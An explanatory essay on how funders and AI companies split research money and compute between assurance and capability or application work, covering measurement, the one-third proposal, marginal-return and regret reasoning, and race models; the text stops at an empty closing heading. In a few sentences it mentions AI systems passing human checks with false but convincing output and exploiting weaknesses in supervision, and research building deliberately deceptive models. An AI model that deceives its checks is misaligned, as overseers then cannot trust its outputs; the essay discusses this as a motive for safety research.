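# How to divide AI research investment between assurance methods and applications

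## What is being divided, and how the split is measured

AI assurance means the methods and evidence people use to establish that an AI system is safe, secure and reliable enough for its use. Companies that develop AI, and the governments and foundations that fund AI research, must decide how much of their money, computing power ("compute") and staff to devote to improving those methods, and how much to making AI more capable or applying it in medicine, defence or transport. These uses compete directly, since a chip running a safety experiment cannot train a more capable model at the same time.

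Assurance research competes on uneven terms with capability and application work, which usually has a buyer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states in its draft stock-market prospectus that new releases drive usage and revenue and that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Some assurance research is commercially useful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model towards the answers they prefer, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. But the paper also identifies kinds of safety research on which leading companies had published little or nothing and were unlikely to gain a stronger incentive to start. These include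 studying the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other and building small, deliberate examples of deceptive AI on which to test remedies. If nobody can sell such work, a funder has to choose to support it and decide how much to spend.

### Assurance, and research on assurance

*A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) searched the literature from 1985 to 2021 and proposes defining assurance as a process that engineers apply at every stage of an AI system's life to ensure that its results are valid, verified, based on data, trustworthy, explainable to a layman, ethical in context, unbiased and fair to users. The survey contrasts this with three older terms from software engineering. Verification checks whether the product of one phase of development meets the conditions set at the start of that phase. Validation checks whether the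 system meets its specified requirements. Testing includes both and also looks for defects. Assurance is broader than all three, since a system can meet its whole specification and still treat its users unfairly.

The word "ensuring" also makes the definition very demanding. More recent official wording is less demanding. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the US Defense Department and two of its research contractors, is more exact. It defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. Under this proposal, which is not binding policy, a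 developer states an assurance claim and supports it with an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by a body of evidence.

The move from ensuring a result to having sufficient confidence in it matters for budgets because how much confidence is sufficient depends on the intended use. Batarseh and colleagues similarly observe that trustworthiness counts for more in health care than in a private firm's revenue estimates. The definition therefore cannot give a single figure for how much assurance is worth having.

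Assurance research creates or improves assurance methods. For example, Delaney and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Burns and colleagues used a language model to evaluate a far more capable one, simulating a future in which people have to judge systems that outperform them. The aim was to learn whether this way of supervising AI could work at all, not to assess a product for a buyer.

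An assurance service, by contrast, applies existing methods to a particular system for a client. The British Standards Institution, for example, sells an audit of algorithms and datasets that offers independent verification that an AI system performs as intended and uses a published technical standard to measure bias. The UK government has separate policies for services and research. It wants to professionalise the market for services, and it has set up a fund for new assurance methods. It estimates that 12,500 people work in the country's AI assurance sector, but that figure is for the industry and would be a poor estimate of the number of assurance researchers. Similarly, Batarseh and colleagues advise developers to reserve time and budget for testing, but this is part of the cost of building each system properly, and a company could follow the advice fully without doing any assurance research.

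The two kinds of spending still depend on each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI. The first level corresponds to the best of current practice, and the second is recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. No client can buy an audit at the third or fourth level today because neither is yet technically and organisationally feasible, so the paper recommends that philanthropists, governments and companies fund research to make them feasible. One technique it mentions is using AI to summarise material too sensitive for a company to show an auditor directly. Work on that technique is assurance research, and once the technique is reliable, an auditor can sell its use as a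 service.

### Application research and capability research

Application research puts AI to a particular use. UKRI, the largest public research funder in the United Kingdom, invites proposals for "applying AI to research challenges" in science and engineering, which fairly describes the scientific part of application research. One example of an application project is RADAR, a UKRI-backed system that detects faults on the rail network in real time, according to *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, a February 2026 release from the British science ministry, DSIT.

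Capability research makes AI models more able in general, whatever they are later used for. In June 2026, DSIT announced two government-backed laboratories for this kind of research, to be hosted by Oxford and University College London (*UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*). The Oxford laboratory, BOLD, will look for fundamentally new ways to build AI that are more efficient and more open. A more efficient way to build models would help railway engineers and cancer researchers, but also criminals.

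The same announcement promises AI that is "more dependable", which sounds like assurance. Projects often fall under both headings, and researchers disagree about whether a clean division is possible. *Safetywashing* (2024) accuses companies of presenting capability gains as safety progress. The arithmetic that follows assumes that the projects have already been sorted.

### Money, compute, staff and papers

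Money is the broadest measure, since salaries, chips and electricity all have a price, but company accounts sort spending into other categories. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists Anthropic's main costs as running Claude for paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Assurance research is part of research and development, and the filing gives no figure for spending on safety research.

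Compute is easier to reason about. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers, which means running models to answer questions or write code. Each unit goes to exactly one use, so the shares add up to 100%. Real companies can move compute between uses in much the same way. Anthropic runs its own as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", in words quoted by Tom's Hardware. A compute share can therefore change from one week to the next, and a figure without a date is of little use. Compute also understates the size of fields that need more thought than chips. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability methods, which translate a model's inner workings into concepts people can follow, without the largest models.

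A head count corrects for that, but it gives equal weight to a researcher with thousands of chips and one with a laptop. It also requires a rule for counting the many people who split their week between assurance and other work. A company might put 15 percent of its researchers on assurance and give them 5 percent of its research chips. An outsider would probably learn more from the gap between those two figures than from either one alone.

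Papers are the only one of the four that outsiders can count without a company's help, so studies often rely on them. The result depends heavily on the search. Batarseh and colleagues searched for the words assurance, validation, verification and testing across machine learning and related fields, then added subjects such as fairness and explainable AI. Their list goes back to the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s. Delaney and colleagues looked more narrowly for research on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They took papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI had put on their websites or whose first author worked at one of the three. They judged most of them by title and abstract, and ended up with 80 papers, each assigned to the single category that fitted best. They also corrected an earlier version that had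 left out some relevant papers because of an error in their code.

A count of this kind misses unpublished work, and companies have reasons not to publish safety research. A result that makes models safer may also make them more capable, so publishing it could help a competitor. Details of a defence could help an attacker. Sometimes nobody wants to write the paper. Delaney and colleagues also report that 39 percent of the safety papers concerned better use of human feedback. That figure does not measure the assurance share, which is assurance research as a percentage of some stated total, such as all the papers the companies published.

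### Three rules, and a company with 100 units

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 40 to serve customers, 54 for capability and application research together, and 6 for assurance research. These numbers are invented, but they are fairly close to the starting split in Gan's model, which is 45 percent for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research.

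The company uses 6 of its 100 units of compute for assurance, or 6 percent. Research of every kind uses 60 units, so assurance is also 10 percent of research compute. The ratio of assurance to other research is one to nine.

A fixed-share rule sets a minimum percentage of a stated total. Bengio and colleagues proposed one in 2024, calling for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Parity requires one unit of assurance research for every unit of other research, so it is a fixed share of one half. If the company keeps the compute that serves customers unchanged and moves compute only within research, the two rules give the following results.

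| | Assurance research | Other research | Customers | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 | 54 | 40 | 10% | 6% |
| One third of research | 20 | 40 | 40 | 33% | 20% |
| Parity | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50% | 30% |

"One third" therefore means one unit of assurance for every two of other research. Readers can easily mistake this for one unit for every three, which would give assurance only 15 units, a quarter of research compute. They can just as easily take a third of all the company's compute instead of its research compute. Assurance would then get a little over 33 units, which is more than half of research compute and so exceeds parity with other research.

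The amount of compute the company must shift to meet each rule depends on where it comes from. If the company raises assurance to one third of research by moving compute within research, it shifts 14 units, and other research loses about a quarter of what it had. If it protects other research and takes the units from customers, it must shift 21, because each added unit also increases the research total, of which assurance must make up a third. The company cannot reach parity by taking units only from customers, because 54 units each for assurance and other research would total 108, more than the company has.

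Under both rules, the amount of compute for assurance can rise as a company grows, even if its share stays constant or falls. In Gan's scenario total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent for safety is twice as much compute after half a year. If the invented company grew to 200 units and raised assurance research from 6 to 9, it could announce a 50 percent increase even though assurance's share of all compute had fallen from 6 percent to 4.5 percent.

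Another way to set the split is by marginal return, which is the benefit of the next unit of research rather than the average benefit of all the units so far. Suppose that a seventh unit of assurance research would prevent harm worth 5, on some common scale, and that the least useful of the 54 other units yields a benefit worth 3. The company should move that unit to assurance, and keep moving units until the next one would do equally well in either place. In symbols, if A(a) is the benefit of a units of assurance research and B(60 − a) is the benefit of the remaining research, the company looks for the amount a at which A′(a) = B′(60 − a), where A′ and B′ are the marginal returns. This works if returns diminish, as they tend to when the best projects come first and suitable researchers run short.

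The rule does not set a percentage in advance. The balance might fall at 9 units, which is 15 percent of research compute, or at 25, which is about 42 percent. It might also fall below 6. The first six units could be worth 20 each on average and the seventh only 1, because nobody is free to use it. People who cite past successes of assurance research to argue for a larger budget are using the average value of a unit, but the rule depends on the value of the next one. Gan applies the same reasoning to the source of the compute, asking whether taking a unit of safety compute from customers or from capability research reduces the risk of catastrophe more for each unit of service that customers lose.

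The marginal return also depends on what others fund. Delaney and colleagues warn that outside funders who ignore what companies are likely to do may waste money duplicating it. A foundation and a company could therefore agree on a method's value and still be right to spend very different amounts on it.

People need to know the current split before they can apply whichever rule they prefer, but the invented company's split could be reported accurately in very different ways. Suppose 6 of its 54 units of other research go to routine tests of new models before release. One official leaves these tests out of assurance because they apply existing methods, divides by all compute, and reports 6 percent. A colleague counts them as assurance, divides by research compute, and reports 20 percent. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and the company's use of compute is the same in both reports. Real figures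 raise the same difficulty. The Indian Express reports that, for a single sample week in July 2026, Anthropic put safety at 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development, and at 12 percent of the compute for the AI-driven part of that work.

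## The case for a fixed share of AI research budgets

The best-known fixed-share rule dates from October 2023, when *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. Three of the paper's 24 authors had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and the others included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Scientists repeated the fraction in joint statements over the following months, but the paper contains no calculation that produces it.

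### From general appeals to one third

Earlier appeals asked for more assurance research without saying how much. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". Galef (2015) announced the letter that January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signatories included founders of DeepMind and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who could sign without redirecting much money because any increase counts as expansion. The letter did describe the pressure that a quota would later be meant to offset. Once AI is commercially valuable, even small improvements in performance are worth large sums, which attracts more investment in improving performance.

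The second of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is that funding for research on beneficial use should accompany investments in AI. This wording implies that assurance funding should rise with AI investment, but it sets no minimum share. The research it covers also extends well beyond assurance, to questions such as how people keep their income and purpose when machines do more of the work. Under two later principles, care and resources should be "commensurate" with AI's importance, and mitigation with the expected impact of its risks. This standard competes with a fixed share because it bases the right amount on the size of the risk rather than the size of the budget.

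The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks less of governments. It advises them to consider long-term public investment in research that spurs "innovation in trustworthy AI", and to encourage private investment too. It counts work on natural language processing and neural networks as AI research, alongside work on transparency and data protection, so a government could claim to follow the advice while paying mainly for applications.

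Bengio and colleagues argued that companies and public funders should spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on "ensuring safety and ethical use", an amount they described as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". The version published in *Science* in May 2024 kept the one-third figure for both groups and added an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety.

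Other scientists had taken up the number by then, though not independently. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between researchers from China and the West, began near Oxford in the same month as the paper. The first meeting's statement appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), and six of its 19 signatories also co-wrote the paper. The wording changed in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came from a meeting in Beijing, and again in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came from one in Venice.

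| Date | Statement | Who should pay | How much | For what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Bengio and colleagues | Major tech companies and public funders | At least one third of their AI R&D budget | Safety and ethical use |
| October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, first dialogue | Leading AI developers | At least one third of their AI R&D | AI safety |
| October 2023 | The same statement | Government agencies | At least the same proportion | Academic and non-profit research on safety and governance |
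| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | AI developers and government funders | At least one third of their AI R&D budget | Safety |
| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | States, philanthropists, companies and experts | A "significant fraction" of global AI R&D spending | Independent research on safety and verification |

The first dialogue also issued its statement in Chinese, with narrower wording. The English version would have developers spend a third of their R&D budgets "on AI safety", while the Chinese version specifies AI safety research. A company that runs existing tests on every new model could count the cost of those tests under the English wording but, strictly read, not under the Chinese.

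In Venice the signatories dropped the number and proposed international funds for safety and verification research, instead of asking each funder to set aside part of its own budget. A wide range of governments and philanthropists would pay into these funds so that the research would be independent.

Summaries of two later statements in the series do not mention a budget share. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the Shanghai statement of July 2025 as calling for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the protection of critical infrastructure, stronger safeguards and better evaluation among the priorities of the latest meeting. Complaints about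 funding have continued, however. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), drawing on a consultation with researchers and funders in ten countries, argues that funding for research that anticipates misuse of AI falls short of the need.

The idea of a minimum share has meanwhile returned, now applied to compute. Gan cites a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that minimum shares of a developer's compute go to customers and to transparent safety research. OpenAI had already pledged to use a fifth of the compute it had secured by 2023 for work on controlling superhuman AI.

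### What the fraction measures

A company that spends one third of its R&D budget on safety can still spend twice as much on capability, so one third is not obviously "comparable" to capability funding. The two amounts match only if the company spends the last third on something else, such as applying its models to medicine. Bengio and colleagues may have had such a three-way split in mind, or they may have meant only that the two sums should be of the same order of magnitude. The difference is large for a company that does almost no application research, because matching its capability budget would take nearly half of its R&D money instead of one third.

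It is also easy to lose track of whether the one-third applies to an organization's AI research budget or its whole budget. The AAAS, which publishes *Science*, issued the press release for the version in that journal. As carried in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, the release gives the request as "at least one-third of their budgets". A research agency that spends $90 million of its $900 million budget on AI would owe $30 million under the paper and $300 million under the press release. Probably nobody meant the larger sum, but a campaigner could quote it in good faith.

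### The argument for a fraction

Bengio and colleagues start from unsolved technical problems. They write that if developers built advanced autonomous AI today, those developers would not know how to make it safe or how to test its safety properly. Some systems pass people's checks by producing false but convincing output. Others behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in their training. Developers also discover some hazardous abilities only during training, or well after release.

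Assurance work needs its own budget because, the authors think, some of the problems it addresses will not disappear as models improve. A more capable system is better at exploiting weaknesses in the way people supervise and test it, so progress in capability makes this problem harder. The 2024 version adds that developers cannot solve such problems simply by using more computing power. Jan Brauner, one of the authors, complained in a University of Oxford release (2024) that the AI world was pushing capabilities ahead "with safety and ethics as an afterthought".

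The money also has to come early. The authors want people to prepare for the largest risks well before they appear. They note that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warn that decades could be too long for AI. A funder who waits for clear evidence of danger will be starting research when its results are already needed.

The arguments so far support spending a lot on assurance soon. The best reason to set that spending as a share of the research budget, rather than as a fixed sum, is that AI is advancing so quickly. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" noted in 2023 that technology companies had the cash to enlarge the latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and that AI was already helping to write the software and collect the data for its successors. If a laboratory spends 30 units on research, 10 of them on assurance, and its research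 budget then doubles every year, the budget will reach 240 units after three years. Assurance would be about 4 percent of that if it stayed at 10 units, but a rule of one third would raise it to 80. The paper does not spell out this argument for a fixed share.

The case for a fixed share assumes that assurance costs grow roughly in line with other research costs. This seems plausible for supervision, since existing methods become harder to rely on as models grow more capable. It is less plausible for methods that researchers can reuse cheaply once they have found them.

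Outsiders can also hold a company to a percentage, such as a third of its R&D budget, more easily than to a vague promise to take safety seriously. The first dialogue accordingly asked developers for a "minimum spending commitment". A common figure might also ease competitive pressure. Bengio and colleagues fear that companies will neglect expensive safety testing to win a race, and a company has less reason to worry about falling behind if it knows its rivals are spending the same share on safety. But this works only if the main rivals take part and everyone can see the accounts. Anthropic's figures for a single sample week are more than most companies publish, but they would not be enough to check an annual promise.

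### A number chosen, not derived

The sentence in the 2023 paper that proposes one third gives a single reason, "given the stakes", which supports a large share but no particular one. The paper cites a list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety, which can show that there is plenty to do but not what it would cost. The same argument would support a fifth or a half equally well. Deriving a specific share would require estimates of how much each line of research would cost and how much harm it would prevent, and the paper has neither.

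Defenders can answer that the exact figure hardly matters yet. If 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, and papers are even a rough guide to money, then one third is 11 to 33 times the present share. A funder who agrees that the share should rise several times over can start increasing it now and decide later where to stop. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait until the exact figure is justified. It is a weaker defence of the proposal as worded, because "at least one-third" implies that the spending is worthwhile all the way up to that level. Someone could believe that the first 10 percent would be very well spent and still doubt that there are enough good projects for another 23 percent.

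Some formal work supports committing to a share before anyone knows how well assurance research works. Gan considers a regulator who must fix a constant share of compute in advance and chooses it by minimax regret. The regret of a share is how much worse it turns out than the best share the regulator could have picked with full knowledge. The regulator picks the share whose worst regret across all possible cases is smallest.

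Suppose, with invented numbers, that the choice is between 10 and 30 percent, and that the total loss from accidents and delayed benefits is as follows.

| | Loss if safety research proves easy | Loss if it proves hard | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent share | 20 | 50 | 15 |
| 30 percent share | 26 | 35 | 6 |

A regulator who picks 10 percent may end up 15 worse off than necessary, while one who picks 30 percent ends up at most 6 worse off, so 30 percent is the safer commitment. In Gan's own model, a regulator who commits in advance loses little across the technologies he tests, unless safety research also makes models more capable. If it does, the loss under each rule changes, and so do the allocations the regulator can accept.

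Gan compares a constant share chosen in ignorance with the best constant share chosen with full information, so this result measures the loss from not knowing the best share, not the loss from keeping the share constant. His model favors changing the share over time when the extra safety compute comes from customers. Under his baseline assumptions, a company should then spend more of that compute early, relative to what customers receive, because knowledge gained early protects against all later danger. The model's probabilities of catastrophe are also assumptions, not estimates. The result gives a regulator some reason to name a share before it is certain, but no reason to choose one third in particular.

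### One ratio for small agencies and large laboratories

A uniform fraction produces very different research programmes. A rail agency that spends $3 million a year on AI would owe $1 million, enough for a handful of researchers who might well repeat work done elsewhere. A developer that spends $9 billion would owe $3 billion and would have to find people able to use it. The agency probably buys its models from the developer and cannot change how they work inside, so even a very good team there might have little effect on the problems that Bengio and colleagues list.

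On regulation, the authors want the most pressing scrutiny to fall on a small number of the most powerful systems, warn against undue bureaucracy for small and predictable models, and ask for governance matched to the magnitude of the risks. This is very close to the Asilomar principle of commensurate effort. If that principle is right for rules, it is hard to see why budgets should follow a single ratio. The proposal exempts small companies, since the only companies it covers are "major tech companies", but it makes no similar exception for small public funders.

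Commensurate effort requires someone to estimate the risk. People's estimates of AI risk differ very widely, and the company with the best information about a model also has the strongest interest in a low estimate. A fixed ratio avoids this problem because it can be checked from financial accounts alone. This advantage is serious, and would justify a rule that fits some funders badly if there were no way to improve the fit.

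The Venice proposal suggests that small funders could pay their share into a common fund. The rail agency's million could then help pay for research on the inner workings of large models, which the agency could never do alone. The contribution would still be a simple fraction that anyone could check, and the fund's managers would choose projects based on where the risk lies. But the agency would lose control over the money and might get nothing that helps with trains. A common fund is less suitable as the only channel for the largest developers, because some assurance research needs access to models that they do not share.

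### What a quota rewards

A company can meet a quota partly by relabeling its research. The invented company with 60 units of research compute needs 20 units of assurance research to reach one third. Suppose it raises assurance research from 6 units to 15, a quarter of the total, and then reclassifies 15 units of application research as product development. Research now totals 45 units, so the company reports exactly one third. More than doubling its assurance research is a real gain, but the reclassification that raised the share from a quarter to a third didn't change how any compute was used.

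The other method is to widen what counts as assurance. "Ensuring safety and ethical use" could include content filters, legal compliance and much of the ordinary work of making a chatbot behave well for customers. A broader category makes the target easier to meet but less informative. Limiting the category to research, as the Chinese text does, helps exclude routine testing but doesn't settle how to count the many projects that serve both safety and capability.

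Spending targets have a more general weakness because they measure money spent rather than results. If a team found a cheap way to detect deception in models, its company's assurance share would fall and might drop below the minimum, even though everyone would be safer. A minimum can also become a maximum if managers treat one third as enough.

Supporters can accept all of this. A company that relabels projects has still made a public claim that its own staff and outside researchers can dispute. At present, companies usually make no such claim. The AI Futures Project's condition that the safety research be transparent would make these claims easier to dispute, because outsiders could see what the money funded. A quota is much harder to fill with relabelled work if the company publishes a list of the projects it counts.

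### Quotas in other fields

Supporters of a fixed share can point to other fields that use rough quotas as commitments. NATO, for example, sets its members a target for defence spending as a percentage of national output. The percentage need not match exactly what each country's defence requires, and many members missed it for years. But it gave allies a common standard for pressing each other to spend more, and governments had to explain themselves when they fell short. A one-third share could work in the same way for AI developers, even though the figure was not derived.

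The parallel with defence spending is weaker on measurement. Official statisticians calculate national output for many purposes unrelated to defence, and the allies share a definition of defence spending. An AI company decides for itself what to call research, and there is no agreed definition of safety spending. A finance ministry would therefore find it much harder to make the two adjustments that brought the invented company to one third.

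The Human Genome Project is a closer precedent for public funders. Its American funders reserved part of the budget for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. That part was far smaller than a third, and the work mostly examined the consequences of genetic knowledge instead of making sequencing more reliable, so it offers little guidance on how large an assurance share should be. But the funders could set the money aside before any laboratory received it, so they did not have to trust each laboratory's account of its own spending. A public agency that funds AI research could do the same in its next budget, without agreement from companies or other governments.

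## The case that applications depend on assurance that companies underfund

A government that reserves research money for assurance has to explain why taxpayers should pay for work that makes companies' products safer. Advocates usually argue that many valuable uses of AI have to wait until someone can show that the system is safe enough, and that companies will do too little of the research needed to show this. If both claims are true, public money for assurance research makes more applications possible as well as making AI safer, so even a funder who cares only about applications should fund some of it.

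### Autonomy that nobody could certify

The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010) contains an early and forceful version of the first premise. In it, Werner Dahm, then the Air Force's chief scientist, gave his own view of where its research money should go over the next two decades. He expected the greatest gains from autonomous systems, which could save staff and act faster than human planners. Engineers already knew how to build far more autonomy than the Air Force was using. But Dahm wrote that they lacked a way to verify and validate such systems well enough for anyone to certify them, and that without it the Air Force could field only fairly low levels of autonomy. He called this "the single greatest technical barrier" to the advantages that autonomy offered in the near to middle term.

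The barrier comes from the number of situations a system can face. A system with 40 inputs, each on or off, has about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a computer running 1,000 tests a second would need about 35 years to try them all. Adding 20 more inputs would make the testing take about a million times longer. Dahm concluded that testers could cover only an insignificant fraction of what a highly adaptive system might face, and the Department of Defense (2018) later described full testing of autonomous systems as "increasingly infeasible".

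The Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification*, on a Pentagon website, describes one way assurance researchers might get around this. Engineers add a monitor and a much simpler backup controller to the complex system. The monitor switches to the backup if the system goes outside set limits. Engineers can verify the backup with older methods, so they no longer have to predict everything the complex system might do. This should suit an aircraft, whose safe limits engineers can write down as speeds and altitudes. It would help much less with a system that advises commanders, because the limits of good advice are harder to write down.

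Dahm recommended developing autonomy and the methods to verify it "in parallel", and warned that the methods might take a decade or more to develop. When Air & Space Forces Magazine asked him where he would put extra science funding, he named this work the highest priority.

He also warned that adversaries might field highly autonomous systems without certifying them at all. This limits the first premise, because missing assurance delays an application only where someone, such as an air force's certifier, can and will refuse an unproven system. Where nobody refuses, people use the system anyway, and the problem is the harm that results rather than a delay in benefits. Preventing that harm is a different and perhaps even better reason to fund assurance research, but it will not persuade a funder who wants only more applications.

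### What holds up AI in British defence

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by Imperial College London, draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. It concludes that one of the most critical barriers to widespread use of AI in defence and security is that organisations lack the knowledge, staff and infrastructure to carry out assurance at scale.

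This supports the first premise, but mostly as a case for assurance services rather than research. The organisations lack the people and facilities to apply methods that often already exist. An interviewee thought national security agencies, which had skilled staff and invested early, generally did assurance well. The police could not test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias in-house, so they paid the National Physical Laboratory to arrange the testing. A government could remove much of this barrier by training testers and certifying the firms that employ them. Part of the barrier does call for research, because testers need new or adapted methods for AI systems that are opaque or that perform worse as their input data changes.

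The interviews also point to causes that have little to do with assurance. Much of the funding for autonomy in British defence will not arrive until 2027. One official complained that if the military bought AI models the way it buys tanks, it would get one model a decade. Another interviewee cited an MIT report in which 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots failed because of problems integrating the AI. Better assurance methods would do little for a pilot that failed because the software did not fit the way people worked. The study therefore gives good reason to think assurance is one bottleneck, but it cannot show how much more AI the armed forces would use if only assurance improved.

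Polls are weaker evidence that applications depend on assurance. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) cites a finding that only 32 percent of Americans trust AI, and expects low trust to slow adoption. But people may distrust AI because they fear for their jobs or dislike the companies that sell it, and a new way to test models would not address either concern.

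### Why companies stop short

Kraprayoon accepts that companies will fix failures that lose them customers or bring lawsuits, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes. He expects them to do too little about abilities that emerge unexpectedly as models grow, attacks by foreign states on AI infrastructure, and dangers that arise when many AI agents interact. The last of these is one of the gaps that Delaney and colleagues identified.

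Useful research can go unfunded even when its total benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose a new testing method would cost 10 to develop and would save five companies 4 each, or 20 in total. A company that funded the method alone would lose 6, while its four rivals would each gain 4 without paying. The rivals' gains are called spillovers. Because each company does best by waiting for another to pay, none of them funds the method.

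The problem is worse because the whole 10 must be paid before anyone has used the method, and a company can't buy a tenth of a working method to see whether it helps. If each company worked alone and in secret, the five would spend 50 to gain 20. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists both spillovers and fixed upfront costs among the reasons the leading AI developers do too little safety research. The problem should be smaller in an industry with one dominant company, because a company large enough to save 12 would pay for the method itself, and its rivals would still benefit.

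Companies also have less reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm. Companies have the least reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace.

However, the second premise does not apply equally to every company. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare the company that provides a language model with the competing firms that build products on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full value of the improvement. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. If real markets resemble the mathematical model, public money would do more good if spent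 on methods that make the underlying language models safer than on methods that product firms already have reason to develop.

### A race between two companies

Competition can lead a company to do less safety work even when that work would benefit it directly. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that divide compute between safety and performance. In the model, a company's chance of winning the market is its own performance divided by the total for all companies, and a disaster destroys the prize for everyone. A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates this effect.

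Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each has 10 units of compute. A careful company puts 4 units into safety and 6 into speed, while one that rushes puts 1 into safety and 9 into speed. Each company's chance of winning is its share of the total compute spent on speed, so it is 50 percent if both make the same choice and 9/15, or 60 percent, for a company that rushes against a careful rival. The chance of avoiding a disaster is 90 percent if both are careful, 80 percent if one rushes and 70 percent if both do.

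If both are careful, each can expect 0.9 × 0.5 × 100, or 45. The other combinations work the same way.

| | Company B is careful | Company B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A is careful | A expects 45, B expects 45 | A expects 32, B expects 48 |
| Company A rushes | A expects 48, B expects 32 | A expects 35, B expects 35 |

A does better by rushing, whatever B does. It gets 48 instead of 45 if B is careful, and 35 instead of 32 if B rushes. B faces the same choice, so both rush and expect 35 each, when they could expect 45 each if both were careful. The chance of a disaster rises from 10 to 30 percent even though neither company misjudges the danger, and the table leaves out the losses of anyone outside the two companies.

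More rivals can make this worse. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) show that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The incentive to rush also grows in the simplified example, where rushing raises a company's chance of winning by a fifth against one careful rival and by more than a quarter against two.

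*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some behavioural evidence. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players in a simple game are a rough stand-in for companies with boards and lawyers, but the result suggests that a company might cut safety work because it is losing rather than because it thinks the risk is small.

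Racing is not inevitable. Unlike the companies in the table, which choose once, real companies can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two companies that choose their speed continuously, and finds conditions in which they slow down without any government forcing them to. When neither is ahead, both pause as long as their AI is only a little more capable than safety research can handle, but they race once the gap grows larger.

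Public money for assurance research would make a race less dangerous but might not end it. Suppose publicly funded methods halve the chance of a disaster in every cell of the table. If both companies rush, the chance falls from 30 to 15 percent. But a company that rushes against a careful rival now expects a payoff of 54, compared with 47.5 if it stays careful, so its incentive to rush has grown. In Gan's model of three companies, safety spending also has a limited effect. The model assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe when companies race. Requiring each company to put 25 percent of its compute into safety lowers that probability to 53.6 percent, while a common rule on how fast they develop lowers it to 4.1 percent.

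The form of the subsidy also matters, because making compute cheaper for every company can make AI less safe. Companies use the cheaper compute to build systems that are harder to secure. Jensen and colleagues model this with three parameters: α is how strongly safety responds to compute used for safety, β is how strongly performance responds to compute used for performance, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a company doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the odds fall by about 16 percent. Making compute cheaper for a single company can also reduce safety, unless the discount is large enough to put that company far ahead. These results give governments a reason to fund assurance research directly rather than subsidise AI companies in general.

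### What advocates ask governments to fund

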